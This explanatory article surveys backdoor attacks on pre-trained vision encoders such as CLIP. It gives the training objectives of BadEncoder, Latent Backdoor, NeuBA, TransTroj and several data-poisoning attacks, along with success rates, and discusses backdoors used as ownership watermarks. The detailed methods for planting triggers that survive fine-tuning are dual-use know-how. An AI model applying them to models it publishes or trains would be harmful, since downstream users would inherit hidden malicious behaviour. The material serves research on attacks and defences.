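# Backdoor attacks on pre-trained vision models and their use to mark or steal models

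## Pre-trained vision models, backdoors and what can be stolen

A pre-trained vision model is a neural network that a company or laboratory has trained on a large collection of images and that other people adapt to their own tasks, such as reading X-rays or recognising road signs. Few users could afford to do this training themselves, so they download the finished network. A backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden response that makes a network give an answer somebody chose in advance when its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Otherwise, the network behaves normally. Because many users start from the same few networks, one backdoor can spread to many systems through no fault of their builders. An owner can also plant a backdoor in a model to recognise copies of it later, which can matter in ownership disputes.

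### Encoders, embeddings and heads

Most of the pre-trained vision models discussed here are encoders, which turn an image into a vector of numbers called an embedding. A good encoder gives similar embeddings to images with similar content. To get a label or a box around an object, the user adds a head, a smaller network that takes the embedding as input. If e is the encoder and h the head, the finished model for an image x is f(x) = h(e(x)). Engineers often call the encoder a backbone once other parts are added to it.

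The oldest way to make an encoder is to train a classifier on labelled photographs, commonly the 1.28 million of the ImageNet collection, and to keep everything but the last layer or layers. Labels cost money, however, and contrastive learning does without them. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, set out a version they named SimCLR. It takes a batch of N images and makes two altered copies of each by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. Training then pulls the two copies of one image together and pushes them away from the other 2(N − 1) copies in the batch. For a matching pair i and j the quantity to minimise is

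ℓ(i, j) = −log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) ÷ Σ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ) ], with the sum over every k except i.

Here sim is the cosine similarity of two vectors and τ is a constant that scales it. The loss is small when a copy lies much closer to its partner than to anything else. The vectors z come from a small "projection head" on top of the encoder. Chen and colleagues discard this head after training, and it is separate from the head a user adds later.

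CLIP, a model from OpenAI, applies the same idea to images and their captions. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million image-text pairs from the internet and trained an image encoder and a text encoder together. A batch of N pairs has N × N possible pairings, and training raises the similarity of the N real ones and lowers that of the rest. The text encoder can then replace a head. A user embeds a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" for each class and picks the phrase closest to the image. CLIP matched the ImageNet accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a standard network trained on labelled data, this way without using any of ImageNet's training images.

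Radford and colleagues published CLIP's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what a network computes. Meta did the same for a more recent family of models trained on images alone, described in *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025). The largest has 7 billion parameters, and the smaller ones were trained to imitate it. *10 Security and Privacy Problems in Large Foundation Models* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) compares such a model to an operating system, where one security fault is a single point of failure for everything built on top.

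### Frozen encoders and full fine-tuning

Whether a backdoor survives often depends on how the user adapts the downloaded encoder. If the user freezes the encoder e, training changes only the new head h. The encoder then keeps any hidden response it came with, although the head must still turn that response into an answer useful to the attacker. Full fine-tuning changes the weights of both e and h, and may overwrite the hidden response.

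In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) compared full fine-tuning with training only a linear layer on top of a frozen encoder. Across ten datasets, full fine-tuning had higher average accuracy on images like those in the training set (85% against 83%) but lower accuracy on images from a different source (59% against 66%). They attributed the lower accuracy to fine-tuning changing the features unevenly, and proved that in a simplified linear network it changes them only along directions that the training images span. This suggests that a backdoor may survive fine-tuning if its trigger never appears in the user's images, but Kumar and colleagues did not test backdoors.

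A user can also freeze only some of a pre-trained model's layers. In *Regula Sub-rosa*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2019) describe a user who copies all but the last layer of an N-layer "Teacher" network, adds a new final layer, freezes the first K layers and trains the rest. Their attack, Latent Backdoor, ties the trigger to layers that the attacker expects to stay frozen. Publishers usually recommend which layers to freeze, so the attacker can encourage users to leave those layers frozen. Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) point out in *Poison-then-Hide* that the attack's success falls from 99% to 0% when the user trains every layer.

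"Fine-tuning" can mean updating the encoder's weights or only training a head on a frozen encoder. Jia and colleagues, for instance, use "fine-tuning a downstream classifier" in the second sense. A claim that a backdoor "survives fine-tuning" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which weights changed.

Some developers freeze a pre-trained encoder and others train it further, so an attacker who publishes one cannot count on either choice. According to *LeVLJEPA* (2026), a main use of encoders trained on images and text is as the frozen visual front end of a model that answers questions about pictures. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) includes an extreme case, in which the researchers froze the 7-billion-parameter DINOv3 encoder and trained only a head of about 2.1 million parameters, roughly 0.03% as many. *EmbeddingGemma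 2* (2026), by contrast, reports that further training of an already strong vision encoder greatly improved results on tasks that combine images with other data, though it notes that earlier comparisons had mixed results.

### BadNets and the definition of a backdoor

The basic framework for this field comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). A backdoored model f gives the normal answer on an ordinary image x, but on x + t, the same image with a trigger t added, it gives the attacker's chosen answer y, the target class. Users normally test a new model on held-out images and would reject one that did badly, so a backdoored model has to perform well on ordinary images. The test cannot reveal the backdoor because those images do not contain the trigger.

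Gu and colleagues planted backdoors by adding triggered images with false labels to the training set. For a network that classifies American traffic signs, the trigger was a sticker about the size of a Post-it note, showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. The three resulting networks classified between 90% and 94% of stop signs with stickers as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean signs was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a network without a backdoor. The researchers also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it on it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

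They then tested whether a backdoor would survive a change of task by simulating a user who retrains a backdoored American network on clean Swedish signs. The retrained network correctly classified 74.9% of clean signs and 61.6% of triggered ones, compared with 72.7% and 70.2% for a network derived from a clean American one, showing that part of the backdoor had carried over. Neurons that responded only to the trigger in the American network also did so in the Swedish one. When the attacker multiplied these neurons' input weights by 20, accuracy fell to 45.1% on triggered signs and 68.3% on clean ones.

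This experiment tested only a frozen encoder, since the user retrained the last three layers and left the convolutional layers, which act as the encoder, unchanged. The inherited backdoor also made the Swedish network err more often without steering signs to a class the attacker chose. To control the class, an attacker has to link the trigger to it inside the encoder, before the user trains a classification head. This is usually done by making triggered images produce embeddings like those of the target class.

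### Measuring a backdoor

A backdoored classifier's clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that it classifies correctly. The attacker wants this to match the accuracy of a clean model. The classifier's attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered images that it assigns to the target class.

An example with invented numbers shows where ASR can mislead. A classifier has ten classes, including the target class "truck", and the test set holds 100 images from each class. A tester adds the trigger to all 1,000 images and counts the predictions.

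| Invented results | Backdoored classifier | Classifier with no backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, same images without the trigger | 93% | 94% |
| Triggered truck images answered "truck" | 100 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Other triggered images answered "truck" | 720 of 900 | 9 of 900 |
| Success rate over all 1,000 images | 82% | 10.4% |
| Success rate with truck images left out | 80% | 1% |

The classifier with no backdoor has a "success rate" of 10.4% largely because it recognises the 100 truck images as trucks. It would do so with or without the trigger, so those images are no evidence of whether the trigger works. With two classes of equal size, counting images that already belong to the target class would give a useless trigger a success rate of about 50%.

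Published definitions differ on which triggered test images to count. The review *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) counts all of them, whereas *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) leaves out those whose true label is the target. Jin and colleagues report both the ordinary rate and a stricter one, Flip-ASR, which counts an image only if the model gave a different answer before the trigger was added. Flip-ASR also excludes errors like the nine in the table, if the classifier makes them without the trigger too.

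The choice of metric can change whether an attack appears to succeed. Jin and colleagues tested the Latent Backdoor attack on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images labeled "tumor" or "no tumor", with "no tumor" as the target. After full fine-tuning of a ResNet-50, the attack's ordinary ASR was 57.02%, but its Flip-ASR was only 1.89%. Almost all the apparent successes were images that the model would have classified as "no tumor" anyway. Success rates on datasets with few classes are therefore suspect unless the researchers explain how they counted successes.

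### Routes into a model

*BackdoorIDS* (2026) describes two ways to backdoor a vision encoder: releasing a compromised one, and poisoning the web data that others use to train theirs. *The Platonic Defense* (2026) similarly divides earlier attacks into those that poison the pre-training images and those, such as BadEncoder, that alter the encoder's parameters directly. Dividing the attacks more finely, by what the attacker controls, helps with questions of blame and defence.

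| Route | In the attacker's control | Outside the attacker's control |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning training data | Some of the images, labels or captions that a trainer collects | The training code, the weights and all later fine-tuning |
| Publishing altered weights | The whole training run and the released file | The user's data and fine-tuning |
| Re-uploading an altered copy of a known model | The copy and the page that offers it | The original training and the user's fine-tuning |
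| Compromising training code | The procedure by which others train | Their data and their choice of network |

Poisoning suits an attacker with no access to the model, since people who train on scraped images cannot inspect each one. An attacker who publishes altered weights can change the model far more freely, but only until its release. In the setting Jin and colleagues study, the attacker has no access to the user's data or training procedure and must guess the kind of task well enough to collect a small set of similar images beforehand. The user decides which encoder to download, what to train it on and how much of it to freeze.

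Re-uploading a modified public model takes less investment than training one from scratch. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-trained Trojan Attacks for Visual Recognition*, describe an attacker who downloads a clean public model, trains it further on a limited number of poisoned images and uploads the result to a page that closely resembles the original. The attacker may not need to do any training. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, edited the weights of trained networks directly, without the original training data. Their attack success rate (ASR) was at least 96% in every case, while reducing accuracy by about 3% or less.

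A checksum, a short fingerprint of a file, should expose a swapped copy if someone checks it. When Gu and colleagues looked at the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular repository of pre-trained models, 22 of its listings had no checksum. One well-used model had a checksum that did not match its file, and none of the 24 comments on its page mentioned this. Gu and colleagues suspected that an innocent update caused the mismatch. Checksums also do not protect against a publisher who planted the backdoor before computing them.

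An attacker who compromises code needs the least knowledge of the victim. Gao and colleagues observe that such an attacker need not see any training data or know the network's design, and could still reach the most victims because so many projects share the same software libraries. Their review also describes attacks by contractors hired to train a model, dishonest participants in training shared by many parties, and intruders who change the weights in memory after the model is deployed.

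### What can be stolen, and the backdoor as a mark

A trained encoder is expensive to make and easy to copy, so it is a target for theft as well as sabotage. The simplest method is to take the weights by obtaining the file, through a leak or in breach of a licence, and then use or resell it. If the owner keeps the file private and offers only black-box access, in which customers send images and receive outputs, a thief can still copy the model's function through model extraction. The thief sends many images, records the outputs and trains another network to reproduce them.

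Attackers can also target training data. Jia and colleagues list attacks that test whether a given image was in the pre-training set, reconstruct typical images from the set, or infer sensitive attributes of the people it describes. A malicious publisher can also prepare an encoder so that it later leaks the private images on which a user fine-tunes it. Finally, someone can steal credit for a model by making a false claim, in which they present apparent evidence that they own a model that another party made independently.

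Owners also use backdoors as a defence against copying, which Gao and colleagues call the "flip side" of the attack. The owner chooses a secret trigger and target and, before release, trains the model to return the target for images containing the trigger. This hidden response serves as a watermark. To test a suspicious service, the owner sends it triggered images and counts how often it returns the target. In the invented example above, a rate of 80% from the suspect and 1% from an unrelated classifier would be strong evidence of copying.

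A backdoor planted as an attack and one planted as a watermark are indistinguishable in the network. In both cases f(x) is normal and f(x + t) = y, and only the planter's purpose and the user's consent differ. Persistence through fine-tuning makes an attacker's backdoor dangerous to users and an owner's watermark useful. A defence that removes unknown triggers from a downloaded encoder will also remove the owner's watermark, and anyone who learns how to plant or find a trigger in someone else's model has part of what they need to falsely claim ownership of it.

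## How a trigger is planted in an image encoder

A backdoor is harder to plant in an encoder than in a classifier, because an encoder has no class labels. Gu and colleagues could relabel stop signs with stickers on them as speed-limit signs, since their network already had a speed-limit class. An encoder's user chooses the classes later, often long after the attacker has released the weights, so the attacker has to make the trigger map images to a chosen region of the embedding space.

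Most attackers choose a region of the encoder's feature space that a likely class already occupies, such as the region for truck photographs. If a user then trains a classification head to recognise trucks, it will also label images containing the trigger as trucks, even if every training image was clean. *The Platonic Defense*, from 2026, still describes the threat this way.

### An example in two dimensions

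Suppose an encoder returns only two numbers, z₁ and z₂, and a user trains a linear head on clean photographs to tell trucks from birds. The trained head outputs "truck" if z₁ − z₂ is positive and "bird" if it is negative. The numbers below are invented.

| Photograph | Clean encoder | Score and answer | Backdoored encoder | Score and answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | (4, 1) | 3, truck | (4, 1) | 3, truck |
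| Bird | (1, 4) | −3, bird | (1, 4) | −3, bird |
| Bird with trigger | (1.2, 3.8) | −2.6, bird | (3.9, 1.1) | 2.8, truck |

The attacker has changed only the last row, so the clean photographs keep their embeddings, while the cosine similarity between the triggered bird and the truck rises from 0.52 to almost 1. The attacker doesn't need to see the user's classification head, because almost any line that separates trucks from birds will put the triggered bird among the trucks.

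The attack can still fail. If the attacker targets an unusual truck photograph that the encoder places at (2, 3), the head scores it −1 and classifies it, along with triggered images near it, as a bird. If the user is sorting cats from birds, the head was not trained on trucks, and triggered images get whichever label it assigns around (4, 1).

### BadEncoder

Jia, Liu and Gong (2021), in *BadEncoder*, turned this idea into a training objective. The attacker starts from a clean encoder e, either their own or a downloaded one, and gathers two sets of images. Reference images show the target class, and a single truck photograph from the internet may be enough. Shadow images are a larger unlabelled collection, which need not have anything to do with the target class. The attacker then trains an altered copy of the encoder, e′, to make the sum L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂ as small as possible, where

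L₀ = −average of s(e′(x + t), e′(r))

L₁ = −average of s(e′(r), e(r))

L₂ = −average of s(e′(x), e(x)).

Here x runs over the shadow images and r over the reference images, t is the trigger, s is cosine similarity, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. Minimising L₀ moves the embedding of every triggered shadow image, such as the bird in the last row of the table, towards the embeddings of the reference images. L₀ alone could let the embeddings of the triggered images and the truck photograph move together to the wrong place, so L₁ keeps those of the reference images where the clean encoder put them. L₂ does the same for ordinary images, so that users notice no loss of accuracy.

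Jia and colleagues checked that all three terms matter by removing one at a time. A classifier built on the clean encoder reached 76.1% accuracy on images of everyday objects.

| Term left out | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 99.7% |
| L₀ | 76.5% | 9.5% |
| L₁ | 75.9% | 59.2% |
| L₂ | 50.1% | 9.1% |

L₂ does not involve the trigger, but removing L₂ (last row) makes the head so inaccurate that it misclassifies the reference image, and the triggered images along with it.

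Across six combinations of pre-training data and downstream task, the attack succeeded 95.0% to 99.7% of the time. Classifiers built from clean encoders assigned images with the same triggers to the target class 1.7% to 46.1% of the time. The highest of these rates was on a dataset of house numbers in which the target digit was the most common class. Accuracy on images without the trigger mostly stayed within one percentage point of the original, but it rose by 8 to 11 points on the house numbers. Jia and colleagues suspect that the extra training improved the encoder's features for those noisy images.

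In all these tests, the user froze the encoder and trained only a head. The objective does not protect the backdoor if the user later changes the encoder's weights.

The high rates also depend on the user's classification head labelling the reference image correctly, which Jia and colleagues assumed in their default experiments. When they tried three truck photographs separately, the success rates were 99.7%, 11.6% and 0.2%, because the head misclassified the second and third. A real attacker cannot check this in advance without access to the head. Using several reference images is a reasonable precaution, since the rate was 99.2% with all three trucks together.

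The attack can work even when the shadow images look quite different from the encoder's training data. With 10,000 photographs of food as the shadow images, it still succeeded on 84.8% to 98.2% of triggered images. An attacker who is unsure how the encoder will be used can also plant several triggers in it, each for a different task. Jia and colleagues planted three this way, and each worked at least 93% of the time.

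They then attacked two public encoders, one trained by Google on ImageNet and OpenAI's CLIP. When a classifier head was trained on top of the encoder, the attack succeeded at least 98.9% of the time on every task. It also worked when CLIP had no head and classified images by matching them to written class descriptions. On everyday objects, this version of the attack succeeded 99.96% of the time, and accuracy on images without the trigger fell from 94.6% to 92.8%. Success rates were similar for traffic signs and house numbers, but CLIP without a head recognised only 30% and 12% of those images before the attack, so few people would use it for them.

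### Latent Backdoor

The Latent Backdoor attack, which Yao and colleagues published two years earlier, also steers triggered images towards a target class. It does so at an inner layer that the attacker expects the user to freeze. The attacker picks a target class that the public model lacks, guessing that a future user will add it. In one of their examples, the attacker alters a face-recognition network that cannot recognise Elon Musk, and Tesla later adapts it to recognise him and others.

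The attacker first retrains the network with the target class included, using some images of the target and others from a similar task. The attacker then computes a trigger, a pattern that makes the network produce inner features as close as possible to those of the target, and adjusts the weights to bring the two sets of features closer. Finally, the attacker puts back the original output layer so that the released model has no trace of the target class. The user unknowingly completes the backdoor by training a new output layer that includes that class.

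With 3 to 50 images of the target, the attack succeeded 96.6% of the time on handwritten digits and 100% on traffic signs, faces and irises. With one image, the average success rate fell to between 46.6% and 92.4%, depending on the task. The trigger had to be computed, because random patterns succeeded less than 20% of the time on traffic signs. The backdoor also reduced accuracy on clean face images to 91.8%, compared with 97.4% for a model built from a clean network.

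The attack by Yao and colleagues requires more knowledge than BadEncoder. The attacker has to know a class that will appear in the user's task, roughly what the other images will look like, and which layers the user will freeze. Yao and colleagues could not make the attack work well in early layers. In their 16-layer face network, the earliest usable layer was the 14th, so the attack worked only if the user left nearly the whole network unchanged.

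When Jia and colleagues compared the two attacks, Latent Backdoor succeeded on at most 24.2% of triggered images and BadEncoder on at least 98.7%. But they gave Latent Backdoor only one image of the target and adapted it to a kind of encoder that Yao and colleagues had not designed it for. BadEncoder clearly needs less data about the user's task, but these test conditions probably explain part of the gap in success rates.

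### Triggers without a target class

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*, removed the need to guess a class. In their attack, NeuBA, the attacker fixes a vector vₜ for each trigger t and adds a second pre-training task to make e′(x + t) equal vₜ for any image x. The encoder trains on ordinary images as usual. The attacker doesn't need reference images or any knowledge of what users will do with the encoder.

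In return, the attacker loses control over which answer the trigger produces. In the two-dimensional example, vₜ might be (−3, −3), which is far from both trucks and birds and exactly on the line that separates them. Small random differences in the training of the head then determine the answer. Zhang and colleagues found that the same trigger led to different labels when they repeated the user's training with a different random seed. They therefore planted six triggers with vectors far apart, hoping to have at least one for each class. The attacker finds out which label each trigger produces by trying them on the finished model.

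NeuBA succeeded 100% of the time for every class in three image tasks, on two kinds of network, even though the user's training also updated the encoder. But the tests were lenient, because each task had only two classes and Zhang and colleagues reported the best result for each class over five random seeds. If six triggers were assigned to two classes at random, they would miss one of the classes only once in 32 tries. The traffic-sign dataset has 43 classes, but the researchers used only two. Six triggers could reach at most six of the 43. The researchers acknowledge that the attack is hard to apply when there are more classes than triggers.

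It also did worse on networks with batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales a layer's outputs during training. On one such network, all six triggers led to the same class in two of the three tasks, so the attacker could not choose the class. Zhang and colleagues saw the same pattern in other networks with batch normalisation, including ResNet, which many experiments in this field use.

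An earlier design lets the attacker choose the target class after the user has deployed the model, so the attacker doesn't need to know the user's classes in advance. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Programmable Neural Network Trojan for Pre-Trained Feature Extractor*, trained a second network alongside the backdoored encoder. Given a picture of the target class, this network produces a small trigger pattern that should make the encoder respond as it would to that picture. On a flower-recognition task, the attack succeeded only 38% of the time with a frozen encoder and 18% after full fine-tuning.

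### Poisoning images with captions

The attackers described so far train the encoder themselves, but a poisoner does not control the training. With models such as CLIP, a poisoner can use the caption much as Gu and colleagues used a false label. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) added the trigger to varied photographs and paired each with a caption mentioning the target class, such as "basketball". Training makes the embeddings of paired images and captions more similar, so it should move the embeddings of triggered images towards those of basketball captions.

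Training could equally move the captions towards the images, which would be useless to the attacker. Carlini and Terzis therefore used many different captions. Training can then match all the pairs with one change to how the encoder treats the trigger, instead of moving each caption separately.

The attack was tested on 3 million captioned images. With the trigger in 300 of them (0.01%), it worked about 50% of the time on a classifier that used written descriptions instead of a classification head. Accuracy on clean images did not fall significantly. Two unrelated images had an average similarity of 0.78 with the trigger and about 0.1 without it, so the encoder was placing triggered images together. Attacks that made the model misclassify one particular image, with no trigger, worked 40% of the time with only three poisoned copies among the 3 million.

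The number of poisoned images seems to matter more than their share of the dataset, at least at this scale, so percentages may make large datasets look safer than they are. With 300 poisoned images, the backdoor was about as strong in a dataset of 3 million images as in one of 50,000. With 75 poisoned images, it weakened only once the dataset grew beyond a million. CLIP's own training set is more than 100 times larger than the 3-million-image dataset, and Carlini and Terzis did not have the computing power to test the attack at that size.

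The poisoner needs to know only the name of a class that users will care about, but poisoning gives weaker control than altering the weights. Carlini and Terzis found that the backdoor could work when images were classified using written descriptions but fail once a user trained a linear head on the same encoder, and they could not explain why. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) keeps their assumptions about the attacker and adds that, in web-scale datasets, images are generally more practical to poison than text.

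### Poisoning images without captions

Contrastive learning on images alone uses no captions that a poisoner could falsify. It trains the encoder to produce similar representations for two altered copies of the same image, so the poisoner has to create the link between trigger and target class within the image itself.

Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021) planted a trigger in the simplest way, by pasting it onto images of the target class. Later papers call this attack, from *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, SSL-Backdoor. In a 100-class subset of ImageNet, they poisoned half the images of one class, about 650 pictures or 0.5% of the dataset. They then trained a linear head on a small set of clean labelled images and counted how many triggered images from the other 99 classes it assigned to the target.

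MoCo v2 and BYOL, like SimCLR, train an encoder by matching altered copies of an image. Of 4,950 images with the trigger, an average of 461 (9%) were misclassified as the target class with MoCo v2 and 1,442 (29%) with BYOL, compared with about 20 with clean encoders. The results varied widely by class. With BYOL, the trigger caused 74% of the images to be misclassified as "gas mask" but only 6% as "vacuum cleaner". Two older methods that do not match altered copies were barely affected, which suggests that the matching makes the backdoor possible.

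Saha and colleagues suggest that the attack works because the encoder can easily match two copies of an image when both show the trigger, which always looks the same. The encoder therefore learns to detect the trigger, and if the trigger appears only on pictures of dogs, the encoder comes to associate it with dogs. Another possible explanation is that random cropping leaves the trigger in one copy and only the dog in the other. But when Saha and colleagues tested a version of this by adding the trigger to only one copy, the average fell from 461 to 52.

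*An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* (2022) describes CTRL, an attack whose trigger is a faint repeating pattern across the whole image. The poisoner creates the pattern by changing the strength of particular spatial frequencies. Every crop contains the pattern, and it also withstands the other alterations made to images during training. The poisoner can keep it almost invisible in the training images and activate the backdoor later with a stronger version.

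Random cropping can also do the work. The attack in *PoisonedEncoder* (2022) combines two pictures in one, so that one crop may show the first and the other crop the second. It was originally a way to make a model misclassify a chosen image, and its inventors extended it to triggers. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning*, refined the idea in an attack they named CorruptEncoder. They cut an object of the target class out of its photograph and place it on an unrelated background, with the trigger some distance away. They then work out the layout that gives the highest probability

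p = (1/S) ∫ p₁(s) p₂(s) ds, for s from 0 to S,

where s is the size of a crop, S is the largest possible size, p₁ is the chance that one crop falls entirely within the object, and p₂ is the chance that the other contains the whole trigger and none of the object. Whenever both happen, training pulls the trigger and the object together.

This seems to contradict the test by Saha and colleagues, in which a trigger in only one copy did little. The results probably differ because both copies in that test could still show the dog, so the encoder could match them by the dog without using the trigger. In CorruptEncoder the two crops share little except their source image, and the encoder can match them only by linking trigger and object. Zhang and colleagues' tests support this account. When they trained without random cropping, the success rate fell from 89.9% to 2.0%, though clean accuracy also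 fell from 61% to 31%. Taking both crops from nearly the same spot reduced the success rate to 0.9% and lowered accuracy by about five points.

They also ran all four attacks on the same four tasks. They poisoned 0.5% of the pre-training images, then trained a linear head on the frozen encoder.

| Attack | Images of the target class used | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| SSL-Backdoor | 650 | 1–14% |
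| CTRL | 650 | 18–35% |
| PoisonedEncoder | 3 | 44–77% |
| CorruptEncoder | 3 | 72–96% |

Zhang and colleagues, who made this comparison, also invented CorruptEncoder, the winning attack, but their low figures for SSL-Backdoor roughly match Saha and colleagues' own counts for MoCo v2, the training method used here. CorruptEncoder's three images came from the test set of the user's own task, which is probably a closer match than a real poisoner could find. Like BadEncoder, the attack depends on the user's head classifying those images correctly. Zhang and colleagues made this more likely by adding poisoned pictures that pair the reference object with other examples of its class, which pulls the object's features towards the centre of the class. This raised the success rate on one task from 89.9% to 97.8%.

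A rate of 0.5% meant about 650 pictures in these experiments, but it would mean five million for an encoder trained on a billion images, such as the Instagram-trained one that Saha and colleagues mention. They suggest that a few hundred poisoned images might still be enough in a much larger dataset, but their results give this only modest support. On the 100-class dataset, the attack had almost no effect at 0.05%. On the full ImageNet, they poisoned every image of Rottweilers, 0.1% of the total, and the trigger caused about 2% of the test images to be classified as Rottweilers and many others as similar breeds such as Dobermanns.

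## Why fine-tuning erases some triggers and leaves others

BadEncoder succeeded at least 95% of the time when users froze the encoder. *Model Supply Chain Poisoning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested it with fine-tuning that updated every weight, and its success rate on a ten-class task was 9.81%. The paper's own attack, TransTroj, succeeded 100% of the time under the same conditions. Both attacks alter the encoder before release so that triggered images get the embedding of a target class. They differ in what keeps those images matched to the target class as fine-tuning changes the weights.

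### Forgetting

A user who fine-tunes the whole model adjusts the weights of the encoder e and the head h to lower the average of loss(h(e(x)), y), where x runs over the user's clean images and y is the label of each. The trigger t does not appear in that average, so nothing in the training keeps e(x + t) near the target class. Because the same weights compute e(x) and e(x + t), every adjustment for clean images also shifts e(x + t) a little. Over thousands of adjustments, these shifts can break the backdoor. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and it can affect anything a network has learned that the new training data does not cover.

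Fine-tuning can erase a trigger because the trigger rarely lies entirely in a direction that the training images do not span, although Kumar and colleagues' proof for linear networks seems to suggest that the trigger would survive. For example, a white square in a corner shares its pixels with every photograph that has a bright corner, and a deep network uses the same edge and colour detectors for both.

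How much one step of clean training damages a backdoor depends on a few quantities. Let C be the user's loss on clean images and B the loss on triggered images, which is low while the backdoor works. Liang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *BadCLIP++*, show that after one step of size η,

change in B ≤ −η ⟨∇B, ∇C⟩ + ½ κ η² ‖∇C‖².

Here ∇B and ∇C are the gradients, the directions of weight change in which each loss rises fastest. Their inner product ⟨∇B, ∇C⟩ is positive when they point roughly the same way. κ is an upper limit on the curvature of B, which is how quickly its slope changes.

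Suppose both gradients have length 1, the cosine of the angle between them is 0.05, and η is 0.01. With κ = 1, the right-hand side is −0.0005 + 0.00005, so the backdoor gets slightly stronger even though the user trains only on clean images. With κ = 20, it is −0.0005 + 0.001, and the backdoor may weaken. If the cosine is −0.05, the backdoor may weaken even with κ = 1.

An attacker can therefore try to make the gradients agree by choosing a trigger that resembles the target class, as TransTroj does. They can also put the backdoor in weights that clean training hardly changes, as the aliasing backdoor does, or look for a flat region of the loss, where κ is small. BadCLIP++ combines a flat region with a trigger that resembles the target class. In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin and colleagues instead use a backdoor that stays inactive until the user fine-tunes the model.

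### TransTroj

Wang and colleagues observed that earlier attacks use arbitrary triggers, such as a patch in the bottom right corner. Nothing in a user's photographs of dogs looks like that patch. If the trigger instead activated the features the encoder uses to recognise dogs, fine-tuning on those photographs would help to maintain it.

They express this with two conditions. Let xₜ be a clean image of the target class, e the clean encoder, e′ the backdoored one and s cosine similarity. A triggered image is *pre-indistinguishable* from the target if

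s(e(x + t), e(xₜ)) > ε₁,

and *post-indistinguishable* if

s(e′(x + t), e′(xₜ)) > ε₂,

where ε₁ and ε₂ are chosen thresholds. BadEncoder aims only for the second condition. The first concerns the encoder before anyone has tampered with it, so only the choice of trigger can satisfy it.

The attack accordingly has two stages. The attacker averages the clean encoder's embeddings of ten photographs of the target class to get a reference vector r̄. In the first stage the encoder stays fixed, and the attacker adjusts the trigger to minimise

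L_pre = −average of s(e(x + t), r̄)

over a large set of unlabelled images x. The trigger is a faint pattern over the whole picture that changes no pixel by more than 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. In the second stage the trigger stays fixed, and the attacker trains the copy e′ to minimise L_post + λL_func, where

L_post = −average of s(e′(x + t), r̄)

L_func = −average of s(e′(x), e(x)).

L_func is the same as BadEncoder's L₂. TransTroj has no equivalent of BadEncoder's L₁, presumably because r̄ is a fixed vector and cannot drift during training.

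When a user fine-tunes on data that includes dogs, training has to keep dog pictures in a region that the head labels "dog". This preserves features that respond to dogs, and the trigger depends on those features. Fine-tuning changes even a clean encoder's embeddings, so Wang and colleagues put it too strongly when they argue that fine-tuning leaves pre-indistinguishability unaltered because that property does not depend on the backdoor. Their weaker claim, that target-class images help sustain the backdoor, is more plausible.

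### The 20-epoch test

Wang and colleagues compared the attacks on three networks that others had trained on labelled ImageNet pictures: ResNet-18 and VGG-11, which are convolutional, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. The simulated user updated all the weights for 20 epochs (passes through the training data). The six tasks were CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small pictures of 10 and 100 kinds of object), GTSRB (43 German traffic signs), Caltech 101 and Caltech 256 (larger pictures of objects) and Oxford-IIIT Pet (37 breeds of cat and dog). The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

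| Attack and network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | GTSRB | Caltech 101 | Caltech 256 | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder, ResNet-18 | 9.8 | 1.1 | 5.8 | 1.0 | 26.9 | 81.3 |
| BadEncoder, VGG-11 | 9.6 | 3.8 | 5.7 | 59.0 | 33.6 | 75.1 |
| BadEncoder, ViT-B/16 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| NeuBA, ResNet-18 | 13.7 | 4.6 | 7.7 | 9.9 | 2.9 | 4.5 |
| NeuBA, VGG-11 | 57.2 | 49.4 | 53.3 | 63.9 | 48.7 | 60.5 |
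| NeuBA, ViT-B/16 | 82.0 | 78.2 | 67.9 | 64.9 | 56.3 | 65.0 |
| TransTroj, ResNet-18 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.7 | 98.8 | 99.7 |
| TransTroj, VGG-11 | 99.5 | 100 | 94.0 | 94.0 | 91.5 | 99.1 |
| TransTroj, ViT-B/16 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.4 | 99.8 | 100 |

TransTroj usually cost less than one point of clean accuracy, though it cost about 3.5 points on pets with VGG-11 and ViT-B/16.

CIFAR-10's ten classes are equally common, so a trigger with no effect would score about 10% if Wang and colleagues counted pictures that already show the target. In that case, BadEncoder's 9.81% probably means that nothing was left of the backdoor. Its 0.09% with ViT-B/16 is harder to explain by forgetting, because a trigger with no effect would score higher. Perhaps the trigger still worked but made the model assign images to a class other than the target, as it did in Jia and colleagues' own tests when the head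 misclassified the reference photograph.

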